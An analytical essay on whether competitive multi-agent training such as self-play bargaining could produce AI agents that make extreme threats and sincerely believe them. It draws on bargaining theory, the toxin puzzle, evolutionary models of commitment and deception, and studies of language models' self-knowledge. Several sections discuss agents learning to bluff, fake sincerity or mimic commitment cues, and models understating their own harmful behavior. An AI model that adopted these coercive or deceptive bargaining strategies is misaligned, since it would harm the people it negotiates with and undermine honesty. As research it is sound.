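# Could competitive multi-agent training favor agents that sincerely believe their own threats?

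## What it means for an agent to believe its own threat

In bargaining theory, a threat is an announcement that the speaker will harm the other side unless it complies. Threats occur in wage talks, price wars, lawsuits and nuclear deterrence. Carrying out a threat after it has failed tends to hurt the party that made it too. Developers now train AI agents by having them compete and negotiate for reward, and such an agent may learn that making threats increases its reward. When it makes a threat, it may be bluffing, or training may have made it an agent that would carry out the threat.

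Suppose an agent is selling an antique clock. The clock is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who has offered $10,000, and nobody else is interested. The agent demands $11,000 and announces that it will otherwise smash the clock. The dispute is over $1,000. Smashing the clock would cost the agent a $10,000 sale and the buyer a purchase that would have left her $10,000 better off. That makes it an extreme threat, one whose execution would cost both sides far more than the stake in dispute. Three quite different agents could use the same words:

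| Agent | What it says | What it believes it will do | What it does when the buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffer | "Pay $11,000 or I smash the clock" | Take the $10,000 | Takes the $10,000 |
| Committed agent | The same | Smash the clock | Smashes the clock |
| Self-deceived threatener | The same | Smash the clock | Takes the $10,000 |

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described something close to a self-deceived threatener. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to twenty for a house but declares that he is resolved not to go above sixteen. The buyer may truly feel resolved because he is convinced that the seller will give in. If the seller does give in, nobody finds out what the buyer would have done otherwise, possibly not even the buyer. Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, make a related observation about commitments that rest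 on feeling alone. A would-be attacker driven by outrage is hard to discourage, yet he "may nonetheless falter at the critical moment". One who has already recorded a video announcing his plan is more reliable, because backing out would now have serious consequences for him.

### The credibility problem

Once the buyer refuses, the threat has failed at its only purpose, and the agent must choose between $10,000 and broken clockwork. Schelling argued that a threatener of this type has no incentive to carry out the threat, either before the event or after it. A buyer who thinks this through will ignore the threat. The threatener does, however, have an incentive to bind himself in advance, if he can find a way.

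In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) study threats in a two-player game. Player 1 can share, which gives her $7 and Player 2 $13, or she can grab. If she grabs, Player 2 can accept $3 and leave her with $17, or punish her, in which case both get nothing. A Player 2 who cares only about money will accept, so Player 1, foreseeing this, will grab. Standard theory predicts that no message from Player 2 beforehand will change this. In the laboratory, however, players who could send threats punished more often, and their threats deterred grabbing. Dufwenberg and colleagues attribute this to the anger people feel when their expectations are disappointed.

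The buyer of the clock doesn't need to be sure the agent is serious. If she thinks the chance of follow-through (the agent carrying out its threat after she refuses) is *p*, then refusing is worth (1 − *p*) × $10,000 to her on average, and paying is worth a certain $9,000. She should pay whenever *p* exceeds one in ten. Very destructive threats can therefore work with little credibility, and Schelling remarked that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe.

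An agent could raise *p* by changing its circumstances or by changing itself. Schelling's remedies mostly change the threatener's circumstances. He can stake his reputation, hand the decision to someone who is paid to carry out the threat, or sign a bet with a third party that he loses if he gives way. These commitments can be undone. The other side can pay the third party to cancel the bet, and after a threat has failed, both sides would like to undo the commitment. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) gives an example of changing the threatener himself, a house seller whose rage works as a commitment device.

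### Can a rational agent intend to do it?

Even a determined agent may be unable to mean a threat simply by deciding to. The best-known reason for doubt is a thought experiment in *The Toxin Puzzle*, by the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983). A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention at midnight, and the money arrives the next morning, hours before the time for drinking. The winner is then free to change his mind. The contract forbids outside help, such as making side bets, hiring a killer to enforce the plan, or having a hypnotist implant the intention.

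The prize is harder to win than it sounds, because the person knows at midnight that by the afternoon he will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. If he plans to form the intention and drop it later, he doesn't have the intention. Kavka concluded that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act itself, so a prize for intending to drink is the wrong kind of reason. The clock seller is in the same position, because it has good reason to intend to smash the clock if the buyer refuses but will have no reason to smash it once she has refused.

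Kavka worked out the version for threats first, in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), which considers a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, while knowing that retaliation would be morally wrong. (The clock seller's reasons against acting are financial, but the structure is the same.) A rational and moral agent cannot form this intention just by pledging to retaliate, but it can start a causal process, such as re-education, that changes its values until it is willing to retaliate. It can bluff in the meantime, and keep bluffing if the re-education fails. Training a neural network is a causal process of this kind, except that the network doesn't choose to undergo it. The toxin contract rules out using a hypnotist to implant the intention, but training can do more or less what the hypnotist would have done.

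Not everyone accepts Kavka's verdict. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, thought it mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin, since that sort of person can collect the million. Threats gave him more trouble. Someone who returns a favor as promised is usually still better off than if he had never made the promise, whereas someone who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if he had never threatened. Gauthier therefore judged a one-off threat irrational to carry out, but he allowed for a standing practice of threatening whose gains outweigh its failures. A seller who has extracted an extra $1,000 from each of thirty buyers can smash the thirty-first clock and still be $20,000 ahead of a seller who never threatens. After only five such buyers it would be $5,000 behind. The practice has a ceiling, too. Gauthier held that no rational agent can knowingly and sincerely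 make an "apocalyptic threat", one whose execution would cost more than the whole practice could ever earn. (His solution to the toxin puzzle itself remains in dispute: Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that it fails.)

A later reply matters more for trained agents because it depends on what will motivate the agent rather than what would justify the act. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, uses Alfred Mele's example of Ted, who is cursed to drink any vial of toxin he comes across and whose intentions persist unless he finds a reason to revoke them. Ted has no good reason to drink, but he knows that he will have a motive that explains his drinking, so he can intend to drink and win the million. Rudy-Hiller proposes that an agent cannot intend an act if it believes it will have no motive at the time that could explain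 doing it on purpose. By that standard, an agent with a built-in disposition to smash any clock it is refused can sincerely intend to smash one, however foolish that would be. A self-deceived threatener, which only thinks it has the disposition, probably can too, since the rule concerns the agent's belief about its future motives.

### Three tests of belief

It is unclear what "belief" means for a neural network. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. A rival view requires some internal structure that represents the proposition. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), which asks whether an AI agent can hold a conclusion against its own judgment of the evidence, warns that an assertion need not express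 a belief. In that paper, whether a state counts as a belief depends on the role it plays in the agent's continuing activity.

An investigator can check what the agent says in private about its threat, what its activations represent, and whether it carries out the threat when the buyer refuses. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it runs, and researchers read them with small classifiers called probes. A committed agent passes all three checks, and a candid bluffer fails all three. A self-deceived threatener passes the first two but does not carry out the threat.

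Asking language models what they believe about the outside world works better than one might expect. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether a single number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, could predict held-out answers. It predicted them well for the most capable models, and the answer to one plain question about probability had more than 90% of that predictive power. The predictions were much worse for weak models.

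But a threat is a claim about the speaker's own future conduct, and asking models to predict their own conduct works badly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, predict their own behavior on nine evaluations of traits such as sycophancy, reward hacking and lying under pressure. The predictions correlated with the measured behavior at only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, and asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Frontier models were not detectably better at predicting their own behavior. The models also understated their own harmful behavior compared with what they predicted for a generic agent. Similarly, *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found that 75% of models overestimated their own altruism. A model that would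 carry out its threat might therefore sincerely deny that it would. It would be a self-deceived threatener in reverse, because it would wrongly believe it was bluffing.

Reading beliefs from activations has its own weakness, because a network can carry information without acting on it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a small model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a grid in search of a key, a door and a goal. Before the model began to reason, probes could tell with 100% accuracy whether it held the key and whether the door was open. Its moves reflected such information less reliably. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose that direction anyway. Editing the activations gave only limited control over its moves, while transplanting reasoning text from another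 decision redirected them. Likewise, if a probe finds "I will smash the clock" inside a network, that information may not govern what the network does.

The remaining check is conduct, the only one that separates the committed agent from the self-deceived one. It is also the riskiest, because somebody has to refuse the demand. Even if beliefs are whatever predicts behavior, an agent can believe that it will smash the clock and then not do it, because the belief should show up in other behavior first. An agent that expects to smash the clock should turn down a bet that the clock will survive the day, and it shouldn't book a courier or prepare a fallback offer. If the agent behaves this way and still takes the $10,000, self-deception is a fair description. Game theory tends to exclude such cases by assumption. In the model of Dufwenberg and colleagues, a player's "plan" is a belief about his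 own future choices, and equilibrium requires the plan to match what he actually does.

### What training rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The agent has a policy, a rule by which it chooses its actions; in a neural network, the policy gives each action *a* in a situation *s* a probability π(*a* | *s*) that depends on the network's adjustable parameters θ. The agent acts, receives a reward *R*, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that actions with better-than-usual rewards become more likely. In one of the simplest versions the adjustment is

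Δθ = η (*R* − *b*) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*),

where η is a small step size, *b* is the average reward, and the last term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. For the clock seller *R* is the money: $11,000 if the buyer yields, $10,000 if the agent backs down, nothing if it smashes the clock. The formula has no term for what the agent believed. Developers can reward particular statements or lines of reasoning as well, but those are still outputs, and Smolin and Wilder contrast the supervision of outputs with attempts to shape the mechanisms behind them. A belief can affect reward only through what the agent says and does, or through what an opponent manages to detect. As long as every buyer yields, then, a bluffer and a committed agent earn exactly the same. When a buyer refuses, the bluffer earns $10,000 more. On its face, this trains follow-through away.

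Self-play is training in which an agent's opponents are current or past copies of itself, so they improve as it does. David Silver and colleagues used it in 2018 to master chess, shogi and Go. Researchers have since applied it to language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists several such systems, including SPIRAL, which trains on zero-sum games, and *One Model, All Roles* (2026) applies self-play to conversation, with one model playing every role. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's loss is the other's gain, so neither can threaten an outcome that is bad for both. Bargaining allows such threats. If bluffing spreads among the sellers, the copies that play buyers learn that refusing is profitable, and their refusals test the remaining threats. Carrying out a threat still costs the seller money each time, so it can pay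 only if it makes enough other buyers give way, as in Gauthier's standing practice.

Self-play, bargaining and other competitive training would favor agents that sincerely believe their own threats only if it selected for both follow-through and belief. Selection for follow-through requires that agents that carry out refused threats earn more over the whole of training than agents that back down, even after counting what they lose each time they carry one out. Selection for belief requires that agents that represent themselves as serious do better than agents that make the same threats without believing them. Either could happen without the other. A policy might carry out threats by reflex, without expecting to do so. Or, if Robert Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others applies to machines, training might favor the belief without the follow-through. No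 known experiment has trained agents in competition and then directly tested whether they came to mean their threats, so for now the evidence on both kinds of selection is indirect.

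## When a real commitment earns more than a bluff

Smashing the clock costs the seller $10,000, so follow-through can survive training only if the disposition behind it earns the money back elsewhere. Economists' main explanation for how it could is that other people recognize the disposition in advance and give in before the seller has to act on it.

Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school from reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding work of game theory, which he hadn't read. He kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations before he wrote it up. The bindings in his essay were mostly external, and later economists studied bindings internal to the bargainer.

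### Anger as a commitment

*On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (Hirshleifer, 1987) argued that emotions can make threats and promises credible, a role Schelling had given to contracts. An angry person retaliates without working out whether it benefits him, and anyone who foresees this has a reason not to provoke him. The economist Robert Frank's *Passions Within Reason* (1988) argued, in Reed and DeScioli's summary, that natural selection shaped love, sympathy, jealousy and rage to work as commitment devices. A hot-tempered person loses fights he should have avoided, but he may still come out ahead over a lifetime if enough people see his temper and leave him alone.

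The temper therefore has to be visible as well as real. If others can't recognize it in advance, it deters nobody and its owner just gets into more fights. According to Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Frank had already found in a 1987 article that evolutionary success depended on both the power to commit and the ability to identify others who are committed.

Commitment by emotion would produce sincere threats. Reed and DeScioli point out that people often don't know what their emotions are for. For example, they feel disgust at a dead cockroach even when they know it is sterile. Likewise, a man in a rage needn't regard his rage as a bargaining tool. He means what he says, and he expects to have a motive for retaliating when the time comes, which is enough for a real intention under Rudy-Hiller's rule.

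One difficulty for the theory is that Reed and DeScioli also describe emotions as good at weighing costs against benefits, so that a starving hunter feels less fear of dangerous prey. If anger worked that way at the moment of refusal, the thought of losing $10,000 would reduce the clock seller's anger. Anger can serve as a commitment only if that cost doesn't reduce it, which is easier to believe when a few dollars are at stake than when the threat is extreme.

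Dufwenberg and colleagues have turned anger into a formula in which the threatener's own expectations matter. In their game of sharing and grabbing, a player's frustration is the gap between the payoff he expected and the best payoff he can still get. His utility is

own money − θ × frustration × the other player's money,

where θ measures how much it matters to him to vent his frustration on the other player. Suppose Player 2 expected Player 1 to share, which would have left him with $13. After a grab the best he can still get is $3, so his frustration is 10. Accepting leaves her with $17 and is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to him, while punishing is worth nothing. He punishes if θ is greater than 3/170, or about 0.018. If he had expected the grab all along, he feels no frustration and accepts, however large his θ.

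So the same person with the same temper may punish or accept, depending on what he expected, and sending a threat can change that expectation. In one equilibrium of the model by Dufwenberg and colleagues, Player 2 sends a threat, expects it to work, and would therefore be angry enough to punish if it didn't. If he had sent no threat, he would have expected the grab and put up with it. His confidence creates his resolve to punish, whereas the confidence of Schelling's house buyer may have hidden a lack of resolve.

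I would not carry the formula over to large stakes.

If θ stays fixed, multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies the anger term by a hundred, which implies that people carry out their threats more readily the more they stand to lose. That seems wrong for most people when $10,000 is at stake.

### Letting payoffs select preferences

Economists usually model a feeling such as anger as a preference. For example, an angry responder prefers getting nothing to accepting an insulting offer. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a method for studying which preferences would spread, now known as the indirect evolutionary approach. Agents act on their preferences, and the preferences that lead to higher material payoffs become more common. A preference for revenge can spread in such a model even though each act of revenge lowers the avenger's own payoff.

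Reinforcement learning loosely resembles this, with reward in place of material payoff and the network's learned dispositions in place of preferences. But evolution compares the total earnings of different agents, while the update rule in the previous section credits each action with the reward that followed it. If smashing a clock makes later buyers more compliant, the rule credits that gain to the threats made to those buyers, unless the algorithm is set up to credit the smashing too.

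*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) shows that which learning rule selection favors can depend on how fast learning rules change relative to strategies. In its simulations, players repeat a game many times and adjust their strategies between rounds of play. A selfish learner adopts a new strategy only if it raises its own payoff. A player using the rival rule tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the two earn about the same, and to close the gap when they don't. In a game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended up cooperating. Replacing one of the two with the rival learner usually led both to cooperate. Yet selection favored selfish learning when learning rules changed about as fast as strategies, and the rival rule routinely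 invaded only when learning rules changed more slowly. The experiment concerns cooperation rather than threats, but a disposition to carry out threats also requires giving something up now for a later benefit.

The literature generally finds that agents can benefit when others can see their preferences. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) cites a result by Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel that the commitment advantage of visible preferences is generic, meaning that it doesn't depend on a few specially chosen games. It also cites Friedman and Singh, who found that vengefulness may survive if observers get at least some information about who is vengeful.

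In bargaining, an obstinate agent can profitably demand only so much. *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) compares obstinate agents, whose demands don't depend on whom they face, with sophisticated agents, who recognize the opponent's strategy and adapt to it. If everyone knows the size of the pie, evolution favors obstinate agents that insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split. Suppose the pie is 10 euros. An agent that always demands 7 does well against sophisticated agents, who settle for 3, but gets nothing from a copy of itself or from an agent that insists on 5. Once everyone insists on 5, nobody can gain by demanding more or less.

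When the environment is noisy enough, adapters survive alongside greedy obstinate agents, and some bargains end in conflict. The working-paper version, *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1995), explains that "flexibility attracts greediness". Most real bargaining is probably closer to the noisy case. The clock seller, for instance, would rarely know exactly what the clock is worth to the buyer.

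Ellingsen's agents recognize each other's strategies. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) asked what happens as that ability fades. According to Wang and Wu's summary, if agents can see each other's preferences perfectly, only efficient outcomes survive, roughly those in which the players waste nothing. If agents can't see each other's preferences at all, evolution favors behavior that serves the agent's own material interest. Similar results hold when agents can see preferences almost perfectly or hardly at all.

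Selection for efficiency alone gives no reason to expect committed agents to disappear if their threats always work. The two parties' combined gains are the same whether the clock sells for $10,000 or $11,000. Value is lost only if the clock is smashed, and that never happens when the threat works.

### How good the signal must be

When a proposer can only partly tell committed responders from bluffers, the outcome depends on the quality of the signal. In a constructed example, a proposer divides 9 euros with a responder and can either keep 7 and offer 2, or keep 4 and offer 5. (The stakes match those of a laboratory experiment on real and faked anger, but the probabilities are invented.) Every responder threatens to reject an offer of 2. Committed responders do reject it, leaving both sides with nothing, while bluffers accept it. If the chance of rejection is *r*, the greedy offer earns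 the proposer 7(1 − *r*) on average and the generous one earns her 4. The generous offer is better for her on average when *r* exceeds 3/7, or about 43%.

Now suppose a cue, such as a flushed face, appears with probability *p* in committed responders and *q* in bluffers. Proposers make the generous offer when they see the cue and the greedy one when they don't. A committed responder gets 5 when the cue appears and nothing otherwise, or 5*p* on average. A bluffer gets 5 when the cue appears and 2 otherwise, or 2 + 3*q* on average. Commitment therefore earns more only when *p* > 0.4 + 0.6*q*.

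| *p* (committed) | *q* (bluffers) | Committed responders earn | Bluffers earn | Proposers follow the cue while the committed share is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.50 | 2.60 | 14% to 86% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.50 | 4.40 | 40% to 60% |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 2.75 | 3.35 | 38% to 48% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.50 | 4.70 | No range: the cue is uninformative |

Commitment earns much more than bluffing when the cue is clear. It isn't enough for committed responders to show the cue only somewhat more often than bluffers, as in the third row, because a committed responder who fails to show it gets nothing, while a bluffer would have got 2. Even if no bluffer ever showed the cue, committed responders would have to show it more than 40% of the time for commitment to earn more than bluffing.

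When *p* and *q* are equal and below 1, commitment loses as long as proposers follow the cue. Sensible proposers would ignore such a cue and go by the overall share of committed responders. If that share is below 3/7, every responder gets the greedy offer, and committed responders earn nothing while bluffers earn 2. If it is above 3/7, every responder gets 5, so commitment ties with bluffing, which is the best it can do here.

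The last column of the table is bad news for any committed responder who is among the first of its kind. Take the clear cue in the top row, and suppose that only a tenth of those who threaten are committed. The cue then comes from a bluffer twice as often as from a committed responder, simply because there are so many bluffers. A proposer who sees it faces a one-in-three chance of rejection, which is below 3/7, so she makes the greedy offer anyway. Committed responders earn nothing and die out. They can start to spread only once they make up more than 1/7 of those who threaten. (The threshold depends heavily on *q*. If only 1% of bluffers showed the cue, it would fall to under 1%.)

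Once more than 6/7 of those who threaten are committed, a greedy offer is too risky even when the responder shows no cue. Everyone then gets 5, so bluffers do as well as committed responders, and slightly better if a careless proposer occasionally makes a greedy offer. Selection for follow-through therefore doesn't eliminate bluffers, because they benefit from the committed responders' reputation.

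How often an agent follows through on its threats at the start of training may therefore matter a good deal. If it backs down from nearly all of them, its opponents have no reason to respect any, and it is only penalized when it does follow through. An agent that starts out following through fairly often could already be above the threshold.

### When both sides threaten

Things change when both sides can threaten. Biologists study this with the hawk-dove game, which grew out of work by John Maynard Smith and George Price in the 1970s. Two animals want a prize worth *V*. A hawk fights for it. A dove bluffs by putting on a display, but retreats if the other animal attacks. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the prize or suffer an injury that lowers its payoff by *C*, so each averages (*V* − *C*)/2. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize. Two doves get *V*/2 each.

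If a share *x* of the population are hawks, a hawk earns *x*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *x*)*V* on average and a dove earns (1 − *x*)*V*/2. When the cost of injury *C* is greater than the value of the prize *V*, these payoffs are equal at *x* = *V*/*C*. Hawks do better than doves when they are rarer than this and worse when they are more common, so the population settles there. With a prize of 2, 20% of the population are committed if the cost is 10, but only 2% are if it is 100.

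Extreme threats thus keep the share of committed agents small, but it doesn't fall to zero. Two hawks meet in one encounter out of 25 when a collision does 10 units of damage, and in one out of 2,500 when it does 100. The average damage per encounter falls from 0.4 to 0.04, but that is not very reassuring if one of the rare collisions destroys something irreplaceable.

Unlike committed responders in the nine-euro game, hawks need no cue, and being rare helps them, since the first hawk in a population of doves wins every prize. This is because a dove can still retreat after discovering that its opponent is serious, whereas the proposer in the nine-euro game can't take back her greedy offer once the responder has rejected it. A strike or a siege resembles the hawk-dove game in this respect because it hurts the other side a little at a time. But if a seller threatens to smash a clock, the buyer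 learns that the threat was sincere only when the clock is smashed and she has nothing left to save by paying.

In self-play, one network could play the whole mixture by fighting 2% of the time and retreating otherwise. It would be neither a committed agent nor a plain bluffer, and it is hard to say what it should believe about any single threat, except that it will probably back down.

### The mimicry objection

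The nine-euro example treats *q* as fixed, but bluffers have an incentive to raise it. As long as proposers follow the cue, a bluffer who learns to show it 80% of the time instead of 20% raises his average earnings from 2.60 to 4.40. If all bluffers do this, the advantage of real commitment shrinks from 1.90 to 0.10, and if they learn to show the cue slightly more often than that, real commitment earns less than bluffing.

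The economist Larry Samuelson made this objection to the whole approach in 2001. Heller and Mohlin restate it using a preference for cooperation, which a mimic can signal, collect the benefits, and then defect. In 2011, Samuelson and Arthur Robson answered the usual defense of visible preferences, which is that people give themselves away by a tightening of the lips or a flash of the eyes. They argued that these signals, and their connection with real feelings, are themselves products of evolution. "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible", they wrote, given how common it is among animals and how many people make a living by misleading others.

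If anything, the objection is stronger for trained agents. The training that shapes what an agent does after a refusal also shapes how it words its threats, and a language model can produce serious-sounding words as easily as any others. How developers set up the training determines whether an AI opponent can observe anything harder to fake.

Heller and Mohlin answer Samuelson by letting deception evolve along with preferences. In their model, members of a very large population are paired at random to play a game. Each agent has preferences, which may differ from its material payoffs, and a cognitive level. Level 1 doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, and each higher level reduces it more. When agents of different levels meet, the higher-level agent has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees the other's preferences and chooses what the other believes it will do. The deceived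 agent then plays its best response to this false belief. If the deception fails, or both agents have the same level, each sees the other's preferences and they play an equilibrium, in which each does what it likes best given what the other does.

Agents become more common if they earn more after a deduction for their cognitive level. Heller and Mohlin call a population stable, roughly, if no small group of newcomers can earn more than the residents.

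Their first main result is that in a stable population every pair plays efficiently, meaning that the pair's total material payoff is as large as the game allows. The proof uses Robson's 1990 idea of a "secret handshake". Suppose that some type of agent plays wastefully against its own kind. A newcomer that treated everyone else as that type does, but played efficiently with other newcomers, would earn more and spread. Waste between two different types is unstable for another reason. If each type does better with its own kind than with the other, whichever becomes slightly more common gains an advantage and grows further.

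The second main result says when an efficient outcome is stable. It compares two numbers. The deviation gain is the most that an agent could gain by switching to another action while its partner keeps playing the efficient one. The effective cost of deception is

*c* = the smallest value, over all levels *n* above 1, of *k*ₙ/*d*ₙ,

where *k*ₙ is the cost of level *n* and *d*ₙ is the chance that an agent of that level deceives one of level 1. The efficient outcome is stable if and only if the deviation gain is no greater than *c*, and in that case every agent stays at level 1. (The result requires a punishment action, one that holds the opponent below the efficient payoff whatever the opponent does.)

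In a made-up prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The deviation gain is 5 − 3 = 2. If level 2 costs 0.5 and a level-2 agent deceives a level-1 agent one time in five, the cost ratio is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and cooperation is stable as long as no higher level has a ratio below 2. If the deception works half the time, the ratio drops to 1 and no stable population exists. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such a population would cycle forever between a phase in which nearly everyone is naive and cooperative and a phase in which agents of several levels play wastefully.

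The agents that keep cooperation stable in the proof are committed to their threats. They cooperate with anyone who always cooperates and punish anyone they can see would do otherwise, however much they lose by doing so. In a stable population, nobody gives them cause to punish. So real commitment can survive the evolution of deception, provided that the burden of deceiving is large enough relative to its benefit.

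In the nine-euro example, a successful fake turns 2 euros into 5, so by the same reasoning faking pays whenever its cost divided by its chance of success is less than 3 euros. Heller and Mohlin assume that deception has a cost partly because agents have limited capacity, so learning to deceive leaves less room for learning other things. A large network probably has capacity to spare for sounding sincere. If so, its effective cost of deception is low, and the model predicts either no stable population or one in which nobody could gain by deviating in the first place.

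### Assumptions that rule out lasting conflict

Heller and Mohlin's first result would be good news if it applied to trained agents, because a stable population would never smash any clocks. But the result depends on several assumptions that competitive training may not meet.

The most important assumption, according to the paper, is that when nobody is deceived, both agents see each other's preferences perfectly. An extension lets each agent see the other's type only with some probability. A somewhat weaker form of the efficiency result still holds for the agents with the highest cognitive level. But in games like the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is no longer stable if there is any chance of failing to see the other's type, however high the cost of deception. In that case, no stable population of any kind exists. Real commitment is therefore much more fragile in this model than the second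 result suggests.

The full version of the first result does not cover splitting a fixed sum either, because it applies only to games in which different outcomes give different totals. In the nine-euro example, 7 + 2 and 4 + 5 give the same total. A narrower result still applies to such games: in a stable population, the agents with the highest cognitive level waste nothing when they meet each other. They may still waste a great deal on reaching that level. Heller and Mohlin give an example based on rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, in which nearly everyone gives up 1 point for the ability to deceive, leaving almost nobody to deceive. This population is stable, and its members earn little more than −1 each.

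Another assumption is that agents care about what their opponents do but not what type they are. When Heller and Mohlin drop it, almost any outcome can be stable, even a wasteful one, as long as it gives agents more than the lowest payoff an opponent could force on them. This requires a cognitive level that takes little effort to reach and is hard to deceive. Agents sustain such an outcome by playing their part in it with their own type and punishing everyone else. In a milder example, their version of the hawk-dove game, agents play dove with their own type and hawk with everyone else, and the more sophisticated deceive the less sophisticated into playing dove. If the exploiter gains more than the victim loses, and extra sophistication takes some effort but not much, several levels can coexist in a stable population, and two agents never both play hawk.

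Population size matters too. Heller and Mohlin assume an infinite population partly because evolution in a finite one can favor spite, the willingness to harm oneself in order to harm others more. In a small group, hurting a rival improves one's relative position. A developer who trains a handful of agents and keeps the highest-ranked could create the same incentive. An agent that smashes a clock, losing $10,000 itself but costing its closest rival $12,000, would move up the ranking.

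The secret handshake also requires newcomers that recognize each other and stop fighting. In Heller and Mohlin's model, any preferences can arise, but a training algorithm usually changes an existing policy in small steps and may never produce two such agents. A population of trained agents could therefore stay in a wasteful state that the model's population would eventually leave.

Heller and Mohlin's agents also learn what each type of opponent does. They mention an exception by Astrid Gamba (2013), who assumes only that players' beliefs fit what they have observed. Under that assumption, preferences that depart from material self-interest can evolve even if nobody can see them. Something similar could happen with threats. If every buyer pays, no buyer finds out which sellers would have smashed the clock, and buyers' mistaken beliefs about them can last indefinitely. But commitment would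 earn no more than bluffing in that case.

Finally, most of these models match agents at random. Wang and Wu instead let agents choose their partners, and find that two kinds of preferences do well. Agents with the first kind put efficient play first and their own payoff second. Agents with the second kind care only about interactions with their own type, and play efficiently in those. When agents can't see each other's preferences, only the second kind keeps its advantage. Partner choice probably helps people who keep promises more than people who carry out threats, since buyers would avoid a seller known for smashing clocks. Self-play removes this check because the developers assign the opponents, so a buyer who dislikes the seller can't go elsewhere.

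## Can bargainers tell real anger from faked anger?

Commitment by emotion helps a responder in the nine-euro game only if the proposer can see the responder's hot temper before making an offer, and only if people who show such a temper actually reject low offers. *Predictably Angry* (van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues, 2014) tested both conditions on real players at the same stakes.

### Picking out the people who will refuse

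At Tilburg University the researchers photographed and filmed 131 people who did not yet know what game they would play. Each then received an offer from a stranger in another room. For 69 of them, the stranger kept 7 euros and offered 2, and 20 of the 69 rejected the offer. Later, 304 observers in Amsterdam saw pairs of these responders, one who had rejected the low offer and one who had accepted it, and tried to pick the rejecter. They earned 5 euros for each correct answer in four randomly chosen rounds. Some saw photographs of neutral faces, and others saw short silent videos of the responders reading out instructions for changing a printer cartridge or acting out emotions on request.

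Observers who saw photographs were right 54.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Those who saw videos were right 51.7% of the time, which could easily be luck. The abstract of the version published in *Management Science*, *Predictably angry* (2018), mentions only photographs. It puts observers 10% ahead of random guessing, which is also about 55%.

It is odd that videos didn't help, since *Dynamic Displays Enhance the Ability to Discriminate Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions* reports that people distinguish felt from posed emotions better when the face is moving. But those viewers were judging an emotion on display, while the observers in Amsterdam had to predict an emotion the responder hadn't felt yet.

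Accuracy was higher when the rejecter belonged to the angriest quarter of responders, at 61.8% for photographs and 58.4% for videos. But this result rests on only seven rejecters, and face-reading software had captured the reactions of only 25 of the 69 responders. Among those 25, rejecters looked somewhat angrier than accepters when the low offer arrived, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.17). The researchers estimated the other 44 responders' anger mostly from facial asymmetry, because it had predicted anger among the 25. Observers also relied on asymmetry more than any other cue, so their higher accuracy with the "angriest" rejecters may reflect lopsided faces rather than anger.

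Researchers also disagree about whether anger makes people reject low offers. The experiment in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* recorded responders' brain activity and facial muscles, and varied whether a rejection cost the proposer anything. Responders rejected least often when the proposer kept her money regardless, which suggests that they wanted to change what she got and weren't simply venting. But van Leeuwen and colleagues cite an experiment by Yamagishi and others in which people rejected low offers even though this hurt only themselves.

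For commitment, the motive matters less than whether other people can detect it, and they seem unable to detect calm resolve. In a second game, responders stated in advance which offers they would accept, and observers trying to pick out the more demanding responders were right 50.5% of the time. A trained policy that routinely carries out threats probably resembles these calm responders more than the angry ones.

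### When the anger is an act

When a negotiator shows anger, the other side usually has to judge how much of it is real. Psychologists distinguish two ways of producing such a display. In surface acting, a person changes what he shows but not what he feels (Hideg and van Kleef, 2017, *When expressions of fake emotions elicit negative reactions*). In deep acting, he changes both, so he really is angry by the time he shows it.

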